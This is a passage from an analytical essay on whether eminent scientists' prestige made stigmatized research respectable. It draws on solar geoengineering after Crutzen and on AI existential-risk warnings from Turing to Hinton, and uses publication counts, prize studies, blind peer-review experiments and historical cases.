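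With numbers this small, one journal editor can also change the trend. A 1996 special issue of *Climatic Change* caused that year's spike in Oldham's curve, and another special issue of the journal raised the count for 2013. Belter and Seidel's curve spikes around 2001, partly because of one journal issue about an iron experiment in the Southern Ocean.

### Carbon removal as a comparison

Carbon removal complicates the story about Crutzen, but it also provides a rough comparison group. Concern about failing climate policy should have raised interest in both approaches, while an essay about reflecting sunlight should mainly have helped its own topic. Oldham's figures allow a comparison from 2008 onward:

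| Publications | 2008 | 2013 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflecting sunlight | 15 | 49 | 3.3 times |
| All other climate engineering | 57 | 104 | 1.8 times |
| Total | 72 | 153 | 2.1 times |

Publications on reflecting sunlight grew about 80 percent more than the rest over these five years, so general interest in engineering the climate cannot fully explain their growth. But this is only moderately good evidence for Crutzen's influence. The comparison starts two years after his essay, because the earlier numbers are too small for a meaningful ratio, and it ends in a year with a special issue and incomplete data. The "other" row also includes general discussions of geoengineering, some of which his essay may have encouraged.

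Patent filings on climate engineering peaked in 2007 and then declined, with a small recovery in 2011. If a general rush of interest had caused the growth in papers, filings should have grown too. Stigma should discourage patents less than papers, because an inventor has to satisfy a patent examiner, not disapproving colleagues. The decline therefore fits the idea that something changed among scientists in particular. The evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion, because Oldham and colleagues found only 28 inventions related to reflecting sunlight in the whole period, and the patent databases were incomplete for the last years.

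About 30 percent of the articles Belter and Seidel analyzed were editorials, letters, news items, reviews and similar pieces, compared with 8 to 15 percent in related sciences. They thought this might reflect a shortage of original research, or that the subject was new or controversial. Much of the early growth was therefore discussion of geoengineering. Increased attention could produce that growth even if no one felt safer doing research.

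Oldham and colleagues describe the authors as senior researchers who had turned to the subject and junior ones who usually worked with them. This fits a permission effect, which would bring established scientists into a formerly disreputable field. But the most published author, Ken Caldeira, had been modeling the idea since 2000 and didn't need Crutzen's permission. We can't tell from a list of names whether the other 400 or so authors had wanted to work on the subject before 2006.

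### Later research and money

Recent counts show that the field kept growing but offer little evidence of why. *Impacts of Potential Solar Radiation Modification*, a 2026 preprint by Decker, Moore and colleagues, reviewed research on how reflecting sunlight would affect people and nature. It found 289 peer-reviewed studies published up to May 2024, of which only 9 percent dealt with human systems and 25 percent with ecosystems. Comparing the 289 with Oldham's 193 would not give a valid growth rate, because Decker's team counted only studies of impacts, while Oldham's counted everything from model runs to news items.

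Funding followed a different pattern from publications. SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026) reports that funding for work on reflecting sunlight rose from $19.1 million in 2011–2015 to $214 million in 2021–2025, an elevenfold increase, or more than eightfold after inflation. Investors in the company Stardust provided $75 million of the later sum, and without them the increase is about sevenfold. The figures begin in 2007, so they can't show what changed when Crutzen's essay appeared. The largest increase came about fifteen years after the essay, which is too long to explain as an ordinary delay.

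Parson and Keith (2024), in *Solar Geoengineering*, credit Crutzen's essay with spurring several assessments and conferences in the years after 2006. They attribute the recent growth in support to wider recognition of how severe climate risks are. Between these periods, they write, research continued but was "marginalized and under-resourced". Keith has argued for more research since 1992, so he would be inclined to think the funding inadequate, but the dollar figures support this view.

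Harvard's Salata Institute (2024) likewise says the taboo on research is gone but concerns about the technology's risks have made research very slow. If so, a low count is poor evidence of stigma, since people can consider a subject respectable and still decide not to fund it. The institute puts research funding from 2008 to 2021 at about $95 million, while SRM360's figures imply only about $53 million through 2020. The two totals agree only if funders spent about $42 million in 2021 alone, so the two organizations more likely counted different things.

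### Press coverage and surveys on AI

Nerlich's count of news articles that mention both AI and "existential risk" did not clearly rise until around 2017, probably too late to credit Hawking. The timing of its rise in 2023 fits Hinton and Bengio's influence, but ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter had all appeared in the months before Hinton announced his resignation on May 1, and a yearly count cannot separate their effects. A weekly count would be more useful because it would show whether coverage rose after May 1 from the level it had already reached in April, though it would still measure only the attention effect. Some of the increase may also reflect a change of vocabulary, as with "geoengineering", since journalists who had learned the phrase "existential risk" could apply it to worries they had previously described in other words.

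Signature counts are even less suitable for measuring a trend. The 2025 statement on superintelligence has far more signatures than the 2023 pause letter, but the two texts asked for different things, and people can sign because a campaign reached them. The totals don't show how many signatories had changed their minds since then.

Anonymous surveys could separate a permission effect from an evidence effect, which none of these counts can do. A researcher who has been worried for years and now feels safe to say so will sign more letters but give the same answer on an anonymous survey, while one who has been persuaded will change that answer too. If public statements increase while anonymous answers stay the same, permission is the better explanation. If the anonymous answers also change, people's beliefs have changed, but the cause could as easily be a new chatbot as a famous colleague.

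Two surveys can show a change in opinion only if they use the same question and similar respondents. Etzioni's and Bostrom's did not, so the difference between their results isn't evidence that opinion changed.

Bostrom's survey is still informative about the period before 2023. If the concern it found among the most cited AI researchers is representative, many leading researchers took the danger seriously years before Hinton and Bengio spoke out. A permission effect requires people who were already concerned. But researchers who care about a danger are probably more likely to answer questions about it, so the survey may have overstated the concern.

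The average answer to a survey can also shift because the field is growing quickly, even if nobody changes their mind. Many of the AI researchers who could answer a survey in 2023 were not in the field in 2016, and these newcomers may be more or less worried than those who came before them. Surveying the same people twice would avoid this problem, although some will have left the field or stopped answering.

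### What happens to a topic after a prize

The best statistical study of prestige and the growth of research concerns prizes rather than warnings. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) uses data on 405 scientific prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, and on 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. It links a prize to a topic if the winner had published at least ten papers on that topic, including some before the prize.

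They then matched each prizewinning topic with five others in the same discipline that had won no prize. For each of the ten years before the award, the matched topics had to be growing in a statistically indistinguishable way on six measures, including papers, citations, newcomers and the number of highly cited scientists. This is much stricter than comparing reflected sunlight with carbon removal. Jin and colleagues measured the gap t years after the prize as:

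Δ_t = log(Y_t) − log(Ỹ_t)

Here Y_t is the figure for the prizewinning topic and Ỹ_t is the average for its matches. Ten years after the prize, the gap for papers was 0.335, which means prizewinning topics were producing about 40 percent more papers than their matches (e^0.335 ≈ 1.40). They also attracted 37 percent more newcomers, nearly half of them publishing for the first time, and 47 percent more star scientists. The gap opened in the year after the prize and kept widening.

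Prizewinning topics varied a lot around these averages, and about 40 percent did not outgrow their own matches. Jin and colleagues rightly describe their tests as non-causal, because the experts on prize committees may sense that a topic is about to grow before its publication figures show it. Matching on past growth cannot rule this out, so the committees may have picked topics that would have grown anyway.

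Funding does not seem to explain the difference. In a subset of 2,853 topics funded by the US National Institutes of Health, prizewinning topics had no more funding before the prize than the topics they were matched with, and their funding stayed level afterward. Research on reflecting sunlight also began to grow long before it received large sums, so scientists may be able to move into a topic without waiting for funders.

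However, this is not an estimate of what Crutzen or Hinton achieved. The ten-paper rule assigns Crutzen's Nobel Prize to the chemistry of ozone and the Turing Award that Hinton and Bengio shared to neural networks. If the prizes had the usual effect, those were the topics that grew. None of these scientists had won a prize for studying the danger he later warned about.

A prize also shows younger scientists that a committee judged work on a topic excellent and that they can build a career there. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, whose interviews Merton had used, suggested that prizes might send this signal or might instead imply that the best work on a topic was already done. Jin and colleagues' results favor the first possibility. A laureate who says that a neglected danger deserves study can't offer the same assurance, since the next grant committee may still think the subject foolish.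 A topic that has just won a prize was probably respectable already, so its growth is weak evidence about how stigma ends.

Jin and colleagues found that topics grew more after prizes specific to one discipline than after general ones, even when they allowed for how often people looked up the prize on Wikipedia. Recognition from within a field may therefore do more for research than wide fame, which would favor Crutzen over Hawking as a speaker. Topics also grew more when the winner had taken them up recently. Both findings come from comparing prizes, though, and a speaker's reputation could work differently.

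Research on reflecting sunlight grew far more than the 40 percent associated with a prize. That increase is large for an established topic, but scientists published less than one paper a year on the subject before 2008, and 40 percent more would have been barely one. By 2013 they were publishing 49 a year. Either a respected scientist who breaks a taboo has a much larger effect than a prize, because others have been holding back work they already wanted to do, or most of the growth had causes other than Crutzen's prestige.

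## Experiments that change only the author's name

Publication counts can't separate the effect of Crutzen's name from that of his argument, because nobody published the same essay under another name. Experimenters can separate the two effects using less prominent texts. They give some readers a paper with a famous author's name on it, give others the same paper with an unknown name or none, and compare the responses to measure the effect of the author's standing.

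### One manuscript, two authors

Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, who worked at the same university, wrote a finance paper together. Smith had won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Nobody had posted it online or presented it, so reviewers could not look up who had written it. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports what happened when the reviewers saw different author names.

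The main comparison involves three groups of reviewers who agreed to review the paper before they saw any author's name. One group then received a manuscript with Smith's name, another received one with Inoua's, and the third received one with no name. Huber and colleagues assigned whole institutions to groups at random, so that colleagues would be less likely to compare notes. They collected 313 reports:

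| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended minor revision or acceptance | Agreed the subject was worth investigating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% | 42% |
| None | 48% | 24% | 50% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% | 76% |

The gap of 42 points in rejections has two parts:

- 48 − 23 = 25 points, the premium for Smith's name;
- 65 − 48 = 17 points, the penalty for Inoua's.

The evidence for the premium is stronger than the evidence for the penalty. In another group, the invitation named Inoua, and the reviewers who accepted it were less critical. The anonymous version did not fare significantly better than the version this group reviewed. Some of the penalty may also be unrelated to rank, since reviewers could have guessed from the names that the two men came from different parts of the world.

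The last column is the most relevant to stigma. The paper's subject was the same for everyone, but about half of the reviewers thought it worth investigating when they saw no name, and about three-quarters did when they saw Smith's. The difference between Inoua's name and no name was small enough to be chance. So a laureate's name can make both a paper and its subject look more worthwhile. But finance was already respectable. Smith's name moved reviewers from lukewarm to favorable, which is a smaller change than getting scientists to tolerate a subject they had thought disreputable.

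Huber and colleagues also measured attention separately from judgment by naming the author in some invitations. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5 percent agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, 30.7 percent when it named no author and 28.5 percent when it named Inoua. Naming Smith raised the acceptance rate by about 8 points, while the 2-point difference between naming Inoua and naming no author was not significant. Fame therefore affected reviewers' verdicts much more than their willingness to read the paper. But reviewing takes hours of unpaid work, and Smith's name might have attracted many more people who only wanted to skim the paper.

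Huber and colleagues think reviewers assumed that a paper by someone so eminent must be good and read it accordingly, which psychologists call a halo effect. They doubt that the reviewers were trying to please Smith, because few of them can have known him and their reports were anonymous. Heavily cited reviewers responded to the names on the manuscript in much the same way as everyone else.

Smith was an economist on a paper about finance, so his name signaled relevant expertise as well as prestige, as Crutzen's did on a paper about the stratosphere. An experiment closer to Hawking's case would put a famous physicist's name on the finance paper. Huber and colleagues also did not send out a weaker paper under Smith's name, which would have shown how many flaws reviewers would excuse because of it.

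### Names hidden by busy clerks

The accident that removed Lord Rayleigh's name from a manuscript also happened many times at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where engineers write technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a draft standard, and the IETF announces each draft in a short email. From about 2000 to 2003, clerical staff often replaced some authors' names with "et al." in these emails when they had too many drafts to process, usually just before a meeting. The full list was still on the draft's front page, where a reader could find it in a minute.

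Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name*, used this habit as a natural experiment. They counted authors as high-status if they had ever chaired an IETF working group, a job somewhat like editing a journal. Drafts from busy periods did worse anyway, so they compared how much worse a draft did when "et al." hid a chair's name with how much worse it did when it hid only the names of ordinary members. This is the difference-in-differences method again.

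Simcoe and Waguespack studied 3,719 drafts that individuals had submitted on their own initiative, about 7 percent of which were published. When the announcement named a chair, a draft's chance of publication was 10 percentage points higher than that of a draft without one. When "et al." hid the chair's name, the advantage fell to 3.4 points, so the visible name accounted for about two-thirds of the benefit of having a chair as an author. In the *Management Science* version (2011), they put the share at up to three-quarters.

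That effect is surprisingly large, given that anyone could look up the missing name, and it rests on only 127 drafts in which a chair's name was hidden. When Simcoe and Waguespack controlled for authors' earlier IETF publications and other factors, hiding a chair's name made almost no difference, but hiding the names of authors with many publications still did. Chairs tend to have published a lot, so it is hard to say whether readers were deferring to rank or to a track record.

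Names seem to have helped partly by attracting discussion. Drafts came up on fewer of the IETF's mailing lists when "et al." hid a chair's name. The difference was only a list or two, but many drafts got almost no response, and authors may abandon a proposal that nobody discusses. Simcoe and Waguespack found no clear effect on the number of replies.

They also looked at 1,326 working-group drafts, which the groups had often more or less commissioned. Almost half were published, and hiding a chair's name made no difference to their chances. The group had already decided that the subject mattered, so members presumably read the draft regardless of who wrote it.

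Research on a stigmatized topic resembles the unsolicited drafts, since hardly anyone commissions it. If the analogy holds, an eminent author should matter most at the start, when no institution supports the topic, as with geoengineering in 2006, and much less after funders begin asking for proposals. The analogy is loose because proposing an unwanted protocol didn't harm an engineer's reputation at the IETF.

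### How far the effect extends

The computer science conference Web Search and Data Mining (WSDM) had always let reviewers see who wrote each paper. For its 2017 meeting, the program chairs randomly split the reviewers into two halves and showed authors' names and institutions to only one half. Each paper had two reviewers from each half. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) found that reviewers who saw this information were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors (odds multiplier 1.63) and those from top universities (1.58) or top companies (2.10).

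A paper with a 30 percent chance of a favorable review from a reviewer who doesn't know who wrote it has odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.63 gives 0.70, or a chance of about 41 percent. For a paper from a top company, the same calculation gives about 47 percent. These effects are smaller than the one Huber and colleagues found, but they apply to famous researchers in general rather than to a Nobel laureate.

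The names also affected which papers reviewers offered to read. Reviewers at this conference bid for papers, and those who could see the names bid for 22 percent fewer and favored those from top institutions. Here the names concentrated attention on fewer papers rather than increasing it. As Tomkins and colleagues acknowledge, this also weakens the comparison of reviews, because the two groups of reviewers chose their papers differently. Those who saw the names may have picked papers because they already liked the authors' work. Huber and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the names until reviewers had agreed to review the paper.

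Tomkins and colleagues describe several earlier experiments. In the most notorious, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted twelve prestigious papers to the journals that had already published them, under invented names from invented institutions. Editors or reviewers spotted three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often for serious flaws in method. The invented names and institutions may not explain all eight rejections, because reviewers disagree a great deal even about the same paper. A leading machine-learning conference once sent some submissions to two committees and estimated that a repeat of the process would accept only 38 to 64 percent of the same papers. Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under the real names, so their experiment can't show how many rejections were bad luck.

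Kanu Okike and colleagues later ran a test with the comparison group that the earlier study lacked. With an orthopedics journal's help, they sent reviewers a fake paper about communication in operating rooms. Some reviewers saw it credited to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, and others saw no names. Among the 119 who completed a review, those who saw the names were significantly more favorable. But the economist Rebecca Blank got a different result when she randomly assigned 1,498 real submissions to the *American Economic Review* to be reviewed with or without names. Hiding names made no significant difference for authors at the top or bottom institutions, but it hurt those in the middle.

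Other results are weaker still. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reports that hiding names reduced prestige bias less than hoped, and that reviewers disagreed more when they didn't know the author, so some of their agreement may come from reacting to the same name. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* reports only weak evidence of bias, and it concerns where authors work, not how famous they are. According to *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review*, controlled experiments are relatively few, many cover a single journal or conference, and their conclusions can be incompatible.

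Scientists may well believe that names matter, whatever the experiments show. IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, began encouraging authors to remove their names from submissions. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* examined 156,015 submissions to 57 of its journals and found that first authors with more citations were less likely to remove their names. They may have expected their names to help, or thought reviewers would recognize their work anyway.

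Citations offer another test, because a published paper stays the same when its author becomes more eminent. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) studied life scientists who gained a prestigious appointment at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Citations of their papers then rose 12 percent above the expected level, according to MIT News' *How the Matthew effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity*. The effect was brief, and Pierre Azoulay says in the article that it was not "overwhelming". People who cite a published paper usually know more about it than a reviewer seeing it for the first time, which may be why they responded less to the author's new status.

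The effect was larger when a paper's quality was uncertain, which fits the IETF results. It was also larger for scientists with lower status when they won the appointment. Another honor may therefore add little to an already famous name, so Hinton's 2024 Nobel Prize probably did less for his warnings among computer scientists than his Turing Award had.

The experiments make it plausible that Crutzen's essay got a more favorable reading because of his name. They provide much less evidence about whether his name changed the field. Reviewers judge one paper confidentially and risk nothing by being generous, and none of the peer-review experiments measured what reviewers were willing to do in public. A name could have a large permission effect without influencing private judgments of quality, and vice versa.

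The papers were also on ordinary subjects. A famous name might help more when the subject is disreputable, because readers have less other information they trust. It might also provoke more resistance, as Crutzen's may have done.

### Speakers who argue against their own interest

Besides their prizes, Crutzen and Hinton had the advantage of seeming reluctant to say what they were saying. Psychologists have long known that listeners give more weight to a claim when the speaker appears to gain nothing from it, or to lose by it.

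In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read an interview in which either a criminal or a prosecutor argued that the courts should have more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. He had neither prestige nor a good character, so appearing to argue against one's own interest can make up for a lack of standing.

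In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken argued that listeners look for reasons, other than its being true, why someone would hold or express an opinion. They may suspect that a speaker's background has given him a one-sided view, or that he is telling an audience what it wants to hear. In the paper's experiment, people read a speech in favor of protecting the environment. When the speaker's background or audience led them to expect the opposite view, they thought him less biased and moved further toward his position.

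A more recent experiment only partly fits this explanation. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, showed 1,850 people an appeal about climate change that stressed threats either to the environment or to US national security. They attributed it to Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military officials or climate scientists. The appeal could have more impact when attributed to Republican or military leaders. Republicans who warn about climate change go against their party's usual position, so surprise may explain their influence. But surprise is a poor explanation for the military leaders' influence, because they are expected to warn people about threats and lose nothing by doing so.

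Crutzen fits the theory well. He was an ozone chemist proposing to study something that might damage the ozone layer, and it was hard to suspect him of wanting an excuse to keep burning coal. The physicist Edward Teller was also eminent, but people would have expected him to recommend an enormous technical fix.

Crutzen's prestige may therefore explain less than the usual story suggests. If readers trusted him because he was an environmental scientist who disliked his own proposal, an unknown atmospheric chemist with the same record and misgivings would have gained some of that trust. The Nobel Prize would then explain why people heard about his reluctance, but not why it reassured them.

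Hinton's departure from Google and his regret about his life's work should have had a similar effect in 2023, because he was criticizing the work that had made him famous. Hawking gave up nothing by warning about AI, so any influence he had must have come from something else. If the theory is right, Hinton should have been more persuasive than Hawking, even among people who didn't know what either had discovered. Hinton did have more success, but ChatGPT may be the reason.

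Hinton's warning was also only partly against his interest. Saying that neural networks may soon outthink humanity implies that his life's work was extremely important. He was 75 and ready to retire, so he had less to lose than a mid-career researcher would have. Listeners probably did not weigh his motives this closely.

The same reasoning is also unfair to people on the other side. LeCun worked for Meta, which was investing heavily in AI. An audience could therefore attribute his confidence to his job without considering his argument about how engineers choose a machine's goals, even though Meta's interests did not affect whether that argument was correct.

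### Voters on geoengineering, researchers on AI

Studies of the two stigmatized topics are more relevant, but none described here compares an eminent scientist with an unknown one. The best of them is about party politics. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (Magistro, Debnath and colleagues, 2025) reports a conjoint experiment, which showed 2,123 American voters messages with randomly combined features to find out which features mattered. The messages presented solar geoengineering as a complement to other climate policy, a substitute for it, or a temptation to stop cutting emissions, and they came from different partisan sources.

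Whether the source shared the voter's politics had a decisive effect on trust and on support for geoengineering, a topic few voters know much about. This effect outweighed any effect of how the message described the technology. But the voters were responding to political allegiance, which a Nobel Prize does not confer. An eminent scientist may therefore fail to persuade people who see that scientist as a political opponent.

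Voters also have no scientific career to protect, so their reactions are weak evidence of whether a postdoctoral researcher will risk working on the subject. Their reactions do affect whether a government will fund an experiment or, as Florida and Tennessee have done, ban it.

For AI, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people. The study compared themes rather than speakers, so it doesn't show whether Hinton's name would have helped. It does suggest that he and Bengio chose the AI risk that is hardest to persuade people to act on. If the public took extinction more seriously after 2023, the message's appeal is unlikely to be the reason.

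A small survey at Harvard in March 2026 points the other way, at least for people willing to spend an evening on the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among people who had known little about the topic, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20 percent lowered them.

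These people had chosen to attend and were already far more worried than the general public. There was no comparison group, and everyone heard the same speakers, so the survey can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of who made them. Newcomers and experts still responded differently. The experts had probably heard the arguments before, and hearing them again in person did not alarm them further. A famous speaker who wants to change a field has to persuade experts like these, who seem to be the hardest to persuade.

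In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked 28 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety and rate how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The researchers preferred technical pieces by machine-learning researchers to philosophical ones. A series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, came first, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI came last. Among other recurring complaints, participants commented that they wanted to hear from AI researchers and disliked speculation.

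The full ranking supports the domain-expertise explanation less clearly than this result does. Stuart Russell, surely the most eminent author on the list, came fifth. Vael Gates, who was not an AI researcher, came second with a talk about interviews with researchers. Participants knew that Gates was running the survey, and they had not yet been paid for taking part. This could have raised Gates's scores, though Gates thought it made little difference and noted that participants were happy to criticize. With 28 participants, small differences in rank mean little. One reader calculated that the gap between Steinhardt's and Gates's average liking scores could easily be due to chance.

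The texts also differed in their claims about AI risk. Steinhardt's series makes no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mentions aligning AI with human aims, as another reader pointed out under Gates and Burns' post on the forum LessWrong. Carlsmith argues directly that AI could be an existential danger. The researchers may simply have liked the least controversial text best. Gates and Burns did not ask how much each piece had changed anyone's mind, and everyone read the pieces in the same order with the authors' names visible.

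A third reader suspected that status explained the complaints. The reader thought people find a claim deep when it comes from someone they respect and speculative when it comes from someone they don't. The reader proposed repeating the survey with the names swapped, so that well-known machine-learning researchers would appear to have written the unpopular essays. Gates agreed that status seemed important but said they probably wouldn't have the time, money or access to researchers to test it.

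## The same warnings from other speakers, and eminent scientists who were not followed

Nobody has tried the LessWrong reader's suggestion of swapping the names on essays about AI risk, and nobody can now publish Crutzen's essay as the work of an unknown chemist. Historical cases are a rough substitute. Other people proposed cooling the Earth with particles in the stratosphere before Crutzen did, and others warned about uncontrollable machines long before Hawking, using much the same arguments. Some eminent scientists have also used their prestige to promote claims with much weaker evidence.

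### Reflecting sunlight before Crutzen

Mikhail Budyko, the leading climate scientist in the Soviet Union, suggested in 1974 with several colleagues in Leningrad that aircraft could release particles in the lower stratosphere to imitate the cooling effect of volcanoes. Crutzen credited him with the idea. In a book published in English in 1977, Budyko argued that nobody could stop carbon dioxide from rising in the short to medium term. He thought that if a cheap way to keep the climate steady existed, people had a duty to plan for it. He calculated that a few flights a day would be enough, according to *Climate Modification Schemes*, the American Institute of Physics' history of attempts to control the weather and climate.

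*Soviet and Russian perspectives on geoengineering and climate management* (Oldfield and Poberezhskaya, 2023) portrays Budyko as cautious. His 1974 paper ended with a warning that the particles might affect different countries in unpredictable ways. Western experts knew of him because he had spoken at a 1966 symposium on the Arctic, held in California by the RAND Corporation, an American research organization with close military ties. Yet English-language writers largely ignored the Soviet debate, which Oldfield and Poberezhskaya attribute partly to the Cold War and the language barrier.

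Language can't be the whole explanation, because translations of Budyko's main work were available. The timing was also bad. Between 1972 and 1975 the US government sharply cut its budget for weather modification, and in 1974 the public learned the full extent of a secret American effort to disrupt North Vietnamese supply lines by seeding clouds. For a few years many scientists also suspected that the climate was more likely to cool than to warm.

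In the Soviet Union the subject carried no such stigma. Keith (2000) notes in *Geoengineering the Climate* that a Communist Party congress in 1961 listed climate control among the most urgent problems of Soviet science. After 2000 Yuri Izrael, a former head of the Soviet weather service, promoted Budyko's scheme again and pressed for the mention of geoengineering research that appears in a 2008 statement by 13 national science academies. Budyko had plenty of standing in a country with no taboo for him to break, but little credit, in Hollander's terms, with the group that had the taboo.

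The 1992 report of the US National Academy of Sciences more closely resembles Crutzen's essay. The panel's chairman, Robert Frosch, had run NASA and was a vice president of General Motors. Its members argued at length over whether to include geoengineering, for fear that people would stop trying to cut emissions, and reluctantly voted to do so. They reasoned that people were already engaged in "a large project of inadvertent 'geoengineering'" (quoted in the National Academies' *Advancing the Science of Climate Change*, 2010), so it was fair to look for countermeasures. One scheme would have used naval guns to shoot 20 million tons of dust into the stratosphere each year, offsetting about 1 watt per square meter of warming. The panel was surprised at how little some of the options might cost and recommended further inquiry.

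Two years later a press release, Stanford University News Service's *Could we -- should we -- tinker with climate to stop global warming?*, said the report had "lent respectability" to climate engineering. But the same release suggests it had not, since Stephen Schneider, who had served on the panel and would later publish Crutzen's essay, said environmentalists had asked him how he could have "gone over to the enemy".

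Keith's review is more consistent with Schneider's experience than with the press release. Most of the climate assessments that followed mentioned geoengineering in passing or not at all. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave it three pages, about 0.3 percent of one volume. The IPCC concluded that geoengineering was likely to be ineffective, expensive to sustain or environmentally harmful, but had not estimated any costs. By 2000 advocates of some methods were trying to avoid the word "geoengineering". The naval gun scheme also hurt geoengineering's reputation. In the NOAA transcript of his 2007 talk, Keith tells his listeners that the scheme makes you "belly-laugh" and that it should.

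The Academy had great prestige and the right experts, and it asked for roughly what Crutzen asked for. Its request may have failed because it appeared in a committee's chapter of a long report, and no particular admired person had staked a reputation on it. Or it may have come too soon. In 1992, when governments signed the UN climate convention, it was much easier to believe that they would cut emissions than it was in 2006.

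Edward Teller, one of the physicists behind the hydrogen bomb, was certainly well known. *Global Warming and Ice Ages* (Teller, Wood and Hyde, 1997), a paper for a seminar in Sicily, proposed scattering away about 1 percent of sunlight to cancel the predicted warming. His co-author Lowell Wood was the physicist whom Keith and Caldeira stood up to contradict. In the *Wall Street Journal*, Teller put the cost of a stratospheric sunscreen at a billion dollars a year, a small fraction of Crutzen's later estimate. Crutzen cited the 1997 paper for a new idea, using small balloons or highly reflective particles in place of sulfur.

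According to the American Institute of Physics history, most people who followed the debate distrusted such visions, which Teller represented only too well. He had been the chief advocate of a missile-defense program that spent billions without producing the intended lasers. Gavin Schmidt thought Teller's estrangement from other scientists had kept them from taking the idea seriously. Schmidt repeated an old joke by Teller's collaborator Stanislaw Ulam that Teller's enthusiasm for some new possibilities was perhaps a sign that they wouldn't work.

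Crutzen's political record was very different. Fahy recalls in SRM360's anniversary collection that Crutzen argued in the 1970s against supersonic aircraft because their exhaust would damage ozone, and in the 1980s helped start the debate over whether nuclear war would darken and chill the planet. That history made it hard to suspect him of favoring big technology for its own sake.

Still, Teller's group had more effect than its reputation would suggest. Distrusted speakers can advance a subject by provoking a competent critic to check their claims. Caldeira ran the climate model because he thought Wood was wrong, and Crutzen later relied on the result.

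### Machines escaping control, from 1951 to 2003

Alan Turing gave an early warning about machines in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk to a Manchester discussion group around 1951. He expected thinking machines to outstrip people quickly, because they would not die and could talk to one another "to sharpen their wits". At some stage, he said, people should expect them "to take control". More than seventy years later, Hinton made a similar argument at greater length about copies that share what they learn. Turing had laid the foundations of computer science and became a fellow of the Royal Society in 1951, but the public hardly knew him, because his wartime codebreaking was still secret. The talk was not published in his lifetime. His contemporaries were still arguing about whether a machine could think at all, and those who doubted it had no reason to worry about machines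 taking over.

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was much more famous. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, he warned that learning machines might act too fast for people to intervene. He wrote that whoever starts such a machine "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really want. Wiener was also known for acting on principle, having announced in 1947 that he would no longer help with military work.

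Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose checkers-playing program was one of Wiener's examples, replied within months, also in *Science*. He wrote that a machine has no will of its own and that nothing comes out of it that people haven't put in. LeCun later made a related point, that machines have no desire to dominate. Wiener's fame may even have put researchers off. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", later said he had wanted to avoid the word "cybernetics" partly so that he would not have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. Stuart Russell and others working on AI safety took up Wiener's sentence as an early statement of their problem about half a century after he wrote it.

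Irving Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking, described a machine that keeps improving its own design in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Hawking and his co-authors credited the idea to him. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. That condition is the only warning in the passage, and Good opened the essay by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Stanley Kubrick consulted him for the film *2001*, and the writer Vernor Vinge quoted him in the 1990s, but computer scientists did not take up the problem of control.

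Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, attracted far more attention with *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which *Wired* published in April 2000. Joy feared that intelligent robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines could copy themselves and get out of control, and he wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work. Criticizing the industry that had made him rich should have helped his credibility. The article set off a long public argument, in which John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who wrote about technology and society, objected that Joy had imagined technologies developing in a straight line with no social response. No recognizable field of research on controlling AI grew out of the dispute.

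Three years later Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave civilization no better than even odds of surviving the century. His book, *Our Final Century*, treated runaway machines as one danger among many, and he seemed more worried about engineered diseases. The Royal Society elected him president in 2005, so the book evidently didn't harm his reputation much. But people greeted his Cambridge center with Terminator jokes in 2012, which suggests that his reputation hadn't yet made the subject respectable.

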